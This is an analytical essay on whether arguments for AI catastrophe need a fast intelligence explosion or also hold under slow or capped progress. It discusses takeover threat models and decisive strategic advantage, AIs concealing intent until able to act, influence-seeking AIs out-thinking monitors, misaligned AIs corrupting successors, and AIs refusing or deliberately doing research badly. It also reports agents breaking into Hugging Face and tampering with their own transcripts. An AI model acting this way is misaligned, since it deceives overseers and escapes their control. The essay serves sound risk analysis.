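Some arguments for AI catastrophe depend more on how fast AI improves than on how capable one system is. To test them, we have to specify the alternative to rapid improvement. Progress might be slow, so that AI passes human level over many years, or it might be capped, so that no copy ever does better work than a capable professional. Critics of the intelligence explosion often treat these alternatives as the same, but an argument that fails if progress is capped may still hold if progress is slow.

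A "slow" takeoff can also be one that most people would call very fast. The best-known defender of slow takeoff is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who took over the gradualist side of the debate from Robin Hanson, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, a test he and Yudkowsky discuss in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

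### A small lead that decides everything

In the classic version of the argument, one AI takes over because its developer was slightly ahead when the explosion began:

1. Several developers are racing, and the leader is a few months ahead.
2. Within those months, an AI that can improve itself goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.
3. The leader's AI is then much more capable than anything its rivals have.
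4. It uses this advantage to stop them catching up, and nobody can challenge it afterwards.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky expects this kind of local explosion, with one AI well ahead of all other projects. Bostrom takes a similar view. According to Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a summary of his book, a machine that reached strong superintelligence months before any other might have time to deal with its rivals and establish a "singleton", a single power that nobody else can oppose.

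The second premise is the one that requires an AI to gain power quickly. *the polarity problem draft*, a paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares how quickly the first powerful AI gains power with how long the next one takes to arrive. If the first needs two years to become dominant and the next appears after three months, the newer AI will be there to resist it.

The model of AI research with the exponents λ and β shows how a loop changes a lead. Suppose a rival has as many chips as the leader and follows exactly the same path three months behind. Suppose also that every improvement reduces the compute needed to run each copy and none makes the copies smarter.

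| How the loop behaves | Leader's copies for each of the rival's when the rival starts | 17 months after the leader started |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | 1.6 | 14 |
| Keeps a steady pace | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Fades (λ = 0.7, β = 1.0) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

A leading developer has at most about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. If all its rivals were three months behind and the loop sped up in this way, the leader would run about one and a half times as many copies as the rest of the world combined. At a steady pace, it would run less than a fifth as many. So a small lead could become very large even if every copy stayed at human level, but only if progress accelerated. The 14-fold figure comes from the part of the curve where the formula is least reliable, and it assumes that rivals never copy or steal the leader's methods.

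Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that the leader might win even without an intelligence explosion. He started from Christiano's expectation that the change will resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Several times in the past 300 years, he thinks, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier, because a single ship of a new type could sink every older fleet. A 30-year lead would shrink to three years if history ran 10 times faster, and to less than four months if it ran 100 times faster. The leader could use all the public discoveries as well as its own secret ones, so it would only have to keep more secrets than any rival, not invent more than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that this would produce one project able to take over the world.

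Current leads are short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag four months behind the best closed ones. Kokotajlo estimates that a four-month lead would be decisive only if history moved about 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. A lead can also shrink when secrets leak. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, although Kokotajlo replies that one company can keep secrets more easily than a whole economy can. He later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed", and offered an improved version.

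If progress is slow, a lead of a few months is no longer enough, and the leader needs a lead of years or unusually good secrecy. If progress is capped, rivals eventually reach the same ceiling, and the leader's only possible advantages are more chips, more copies or better access. AlexMennen points out that without an explosion, many AIs might still gain a decisive advantage over humanity even if none of them gained one over the others.

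### A single attempt at alignment

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people have to align AI correctly on the "first critical try", the first time a misaligned system would be powerful enough to kill everyone. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive to learn from this one. The argument works only if weaker systems have not already failed in the same way, because developers could have found the fault in those systems and corrected it.

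Rapid self-improvement most directly supports the premise that society won't get to learn from weaker systems first. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if a self-improvement loop produces larger jumps between releases, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. If progress is slow, those systems exist, and people may use them for years before more capable ones arrive.

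Yudkowsky replied to this in his exchange with Christiano. Suppose an AI can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, and they may be pleased that it avoids everything they consider bad. A slightly better AI, perhaps finished two hours later, can hide everything, so it acts. The behaviour changes suddenly even though the ability to hide has grown smoothly.

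This shows that gradual progress doesn't guarantee a warning. But the reply works only if every intermediate system is patient and judges its chances correctly. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were impatient and misjudged their chances. Chan and colleagues report that the agents tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions, and investigators found out. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over, so the incident is weak evidence about systems that would try to take over. Still, the longer AI remains bad at concealment, the more copies there are in more situations, and the more likely one is to give itself away.

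People also have to respond to a warning, and Yudkowsky doubts they would do so sensibly. He gave Covid as an example in 2021, complaining that nobody was rushing to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had nearly enough vaccine for themselves.

Gradual progress makes AI testing more informative, because each model is only a little more capable than the last. But even if progress is very gradual, an AI that behaves well in tests may behave differently when it has a better chance of succeeding at something harmful. A clerk who never steals from a till with £100 in it may steal from a vault, and the only way to find out for certain is to give the clerk access to the vault.

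If AI is capped at human level, no single copy becomes able to defeat everyone. The critical moment then comes when there are enough copies, with enough access, that people could no longer undo what the copies did. People can control much of this by handing over access in stages, one ministry or region at a time, and taking it back if something goes wrong. Mennen adds that a less capable AI should be easier to align, since it is worse at exploiting the difference between the goal its developers gave it and the one they meant. The argument is therefore weaker at human level, because people would get several attempts, but the last and most dangerous step would still be partly untested.

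### Inventions that nobody could foresee

Yudkowsky doesn't expect people to see an AI takeover coming from changes in economic growth. In 2021 he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The AI would have secretly designed something people had no defence against, such as microscopic machines.

In 2013 Yudkowsky explained why he thought one AI might out-invent all of civilisation. Most people aren't scientists, most scientists aren't working on any given problem, and those working on it spend much of their time on other things and repeat one another's work. Human brains also waste most of their computing power when they do tasks that evolution didn't prepare them for. The chess program Deep Rybka 3.0 was far stronger than the world champion Garry Kasparov while using 2.8 billion operations a second, less than a millionth of a crude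 estimate for the brain. Yudkowsky concluded that a moderately well-funded project might be able to buy as much effective brainpower as humanity applies to the problems that matter.

This part of his case requires an AI that does research much more efficiently than people, but it doesn't require rapid improvement, since slow progress could also produce such an AI. If progress were slow, though, other developers and governments would have AIs nearly as good by the time one AI could design such a weapon. Those AIs could look for the same design and prepare against it. They might fail, since a defence can be harder to build than a weapon, but the attacker couldn't count on surprise.

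Under the cap, no copy thinks of anything that a capable professional couldn't, so we can no longer assume that nobody could foresee the invention. But weapons that experts foresee can still be decisive. The Manhattan Project employed human scientists and had Soviet spies inside it, yet according to Kokotajlo the Soviet Union needed four more years to make its own bomb. A secret project staffed by human-level copies might likewise produce something that its rivals understood but couldn't match in time.

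An AI that designed a new technology would still have to build it. Chan and colleagues note that even AI that is superhuman in general might not speed up technology much, because running experiments and setting up a supply of specialised materials take time. The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that a large, hidden and well-equipped project could surprise the world, which is a reason to watch laboratories and factories as well as models.

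### Past human level, but slowly

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that catastrophe probably won't come from a powerful AI taking its creators by surprise. It describes two other ways things could go wrong if developers don't learn how to make AIs try to do what people want.

One argument involves goals that are easy to measure. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and persuading people is easier than helping them find out what is true. AI can try huge numbers of strategies and keep the ones that improve the measured result, so it widens the gap between progress on goals that are easy to measure and progress on goals that are hard to measure. Police systems might suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. People would notice and fix such failures for a while, but eventually the fixes would be too complicated to make without AI. Many people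 would be getting richer, so there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

The other scenario involves AIs that want influence. Such an AI would do well in training because that is how it gets deployed, and it would stay helpful as long as people could recover from its misbehaviour. Once institutions depended so heavily on AI that they couldn't survive many systems failing together, a war or serious cyberattack might trigger the failure. The failure might also happen quietly, with generals giving an order and finding that it isn't carried out.

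Capping AI at human-level ability undermines the story about influence-seeking AIs but not the one about measurable goals. An overseer must know more than influence-seeking AIs do to root them out, and Christiano expects the AIs eventually to out-think whatever polices them. That premise fails at human level, because a monitor can be as clever as the copy it watches, but it eventually holds if AI passes human level slowly. The story about measurable goals only requires AI to do more work than people can judge, so it still holds under the cap, where it looks much like gradual disempowerment.

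Large numbers of AIs might also partly substitute for greater ability. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". Together the AIs would be much more powerful than humanity, and people couldn't go back, because they would have no other way of getting things done and the AIs, which would be doing nearly everything, wouldn't want them to. A hundred billion is nearly 600 times the high estimate for one large developer in late 2026, so this outcome is some way off even if he is right.

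Slow progress would give people time to notice dangers, and Mennen thinks this matters a great deal. He argues that dangers that don't involve an intelligence explosion should be more predictable, so people could deal with them at the last minute, and those working far in advance might do better to concentrate on the explosion. That is reasonable for an AI that makes an identifiable bid for power, but Christiano's first story has no clear last point at which people could step in. Christiano considers fast progress a risk factor but writes, "I'm scared even if we have several years".

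### What a faster loop adds to other dangers

Rapid self-improvement would also worsen dangers that exist without it. Chan and colleagues describe how it would leave less time to adapt and weaken both human oversight and checks on power. Ord gives an overlapping list and stresses that self-improvement probably speeds up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it.

Time is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose a law takes two years to draft, pass and enforce. If AI progress doubles in speed, those two years bring four years' worth of progress at the old pace. If it speeds up tenfold, they bring 20 years' worth, and the law might deal with systems that nobody uses any more. The order of events also matters. Chan and colleagues warn that models able to help with biology might arrive before good safeguards against misuse.

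AI can speed up safety research too, which some count as a reason for hope. Whether that is enough depends on how much safety and capability research each speed up. If capability research went ten times as fast and safety research five times as fast, safety would fall behind each year by five years of work at the original pace. Safety research might keep up where a computer can check the results, but people need time to discuss what an AI should be allowed to do, and rapid self-improvement doesn't speed that up.

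Oversight weakens as people do less of the research, and Chan and colleagues add that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. In a loop where AIs help train their successors, one misaligned AI could also corrupt the next, which could do the same to the one after it. Ord worries that a single AI could affect every later system this way. The AI would need only enough skill to tamper with data or code unnoticed, so this danger begins at human level. The faster the loop runs, the more generations inherit the fault before somebody finds it.

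If governments believe that a rival's modest lead in AI is about to become decisive, they have a reason to threaten or attack first, as Chan and colleagues point out. That belief could start a war even if an intelligence explosion never came. Wide diffusion of AI would make the belief less plausible, and so would a lead in areas where defence is easier than attack.

Ord lists some restrictions aimed at these effects, such as limits on how much capability may increase per month, compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and meaningful human control over the research. A monthly limit would help most with dangers that come from society having too little time, and would do little against a terrorist using an existing model.

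### Would AI stop at human level?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, think the capped case is of little interest because AI won't stay at human level. They point out that in the board game Go, AI went from never having beaten a professional to beating the best in about a year. Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. A developer can give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting more chips, while childbirth limited how large the human brain could evolve to be. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and forcefully.

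The forecast that AI will pass human level looks strong, since it already has in parts of mathematics and nobody has found a reason why other fields should be different. It is less clear how long AI will stay near that level. Go supports MIRI's view that this period will be short, but in chess, computers took about 30 years to get from beating amateurs to beating the world champion.

Even a few years between human-level and superhuman AI would matter. In that time, copies of a human-level AI could do a great deal of safety research, or governments could give them so much work that nobody could switch them off. An argument about superhuman AI that skips those years leaves out much of what would decide whether people were ready for it.

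In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib doubts a different step, that AIs would want to improve themselves. He argues that an improved AI threatens the original for the same reasons that it threatens people. For example, an AI that gets credit for each paper clip it makes might build a more capable copy with the same rule. The copy would get credit only for its own paper clips, so the two would compete for steel, and the original would be likely to lose.

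Salib's conclusion depends on the order in which three abilities appear: improving AI, recognising that a misaligned AI is dangerous, and aligning a more capable one. He thinks roughly human intelligence is more than enough to recognise the danger, while even people find alignment hard. A human-level AI would therefore hold off on building a more capable successor until it knew how to give it the right goals. He predicts that progress would level off for a time at about human level, at least if it were up to AIs, and thinks they could cooperate to prevent an arms race among themselves.

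But AIs might not get to decide, because people run the loop. Claude leads some of Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave it the work. To stop, AIs would have to refuse or deliberately do the work badly. If they managed that together, they would prevent an intelligence explosion, but they would no longer be following instructions, which is also worrying. An AI that knew how to pass on its own goals would have a reason to do so secretly, as in Ord's worry about corrupted successors. Salib's argument also assumes that AIs have strong and lasting goals of their own, and it is unclear whether today's models do.

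He still thinks AI could be dangerous. People might build superintelligence without help from AIs, and he thinks the dangers from AI below that level could be as serious as nuclear war or a pandemic. If self-improvement is less likely than most writers assume, he wants regulators to pay more attention to those dangers.

### "No explosion, so no catastrophe"

Other sceptics do draw the reassuring conclusion. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) breaks Bostrom's argument into propositions and disputes the one about speed. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the difficulty stays constant while the AI's own effort rises with its intelligence, growth is exponential. If the difficulty also rises in step with intelligence, growth settles at a constant rate and there is no intelligence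 explosion.

Benthall then asks how an AI could get better at prediction, which most intelligent work requires. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations were perfect. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It couldn't improve its starting assumptions by reflection alone, and it would have to interact with the world to get more data. He infers that an AI can't improve itself explosively just by rewriting its own code, and concludes that concern about a superintelligent takeover is misplaced and that attention should turn to data policy.

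The first inference may be right, but the second doesn't follow from his propositions. One is that an AI will probably gain a decisive advantage if there is an explosion, and another is that any system sufficiently more intelligent than the rest will have such an advantage. Neither implies that an explosion is the only way to gain one. An AI whose intelligence grew at a constant rate would still pass human level. Developers could also give it hardware and data that it couldn't get on its own, and they are spending enormous sums to do so.

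El Louadi argues from evidence rather than a model that 60 years without an intelligence explosion should make us more sceptical of near-term existential catastrophe. This is a fair reason to lower the probability of an explosion, though a weaker one now that Anthropic's progress has sped up. It is little evidence against a catastrophe that wouldn't need an explosion.

If there is no intelligence explosion, arguments that need one as a premise fail. These include the claim that a lead of a few months will decide everything, the version of the single-attempt argument in which no intermediate systems exist, and the story in which one AI wins through its inventions before anyone else has a comparable system. Arguments about AI passing human level slowly, takeover by many human-level copies, misuse, a coup from inside the state, or gradual disempowerment don't need an explosion, so its absence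 doesn't refute them.

If there will be no intelligence explosion, how reassured a sceptic should be depends on how much risk remains. Suppose someone gives an explosion a 50% chance and thinks the risk of catastrophe is 16% with one and 4% without. Their overall risk is 10%, and proof that there will be no explosion would cut it to 4%. If they thought the risk without an explosion was 14%, the same proof would only cut their overall risk from 15% to 14%. Neither Benthall nor El Louadi estimates the risk without an explosion.
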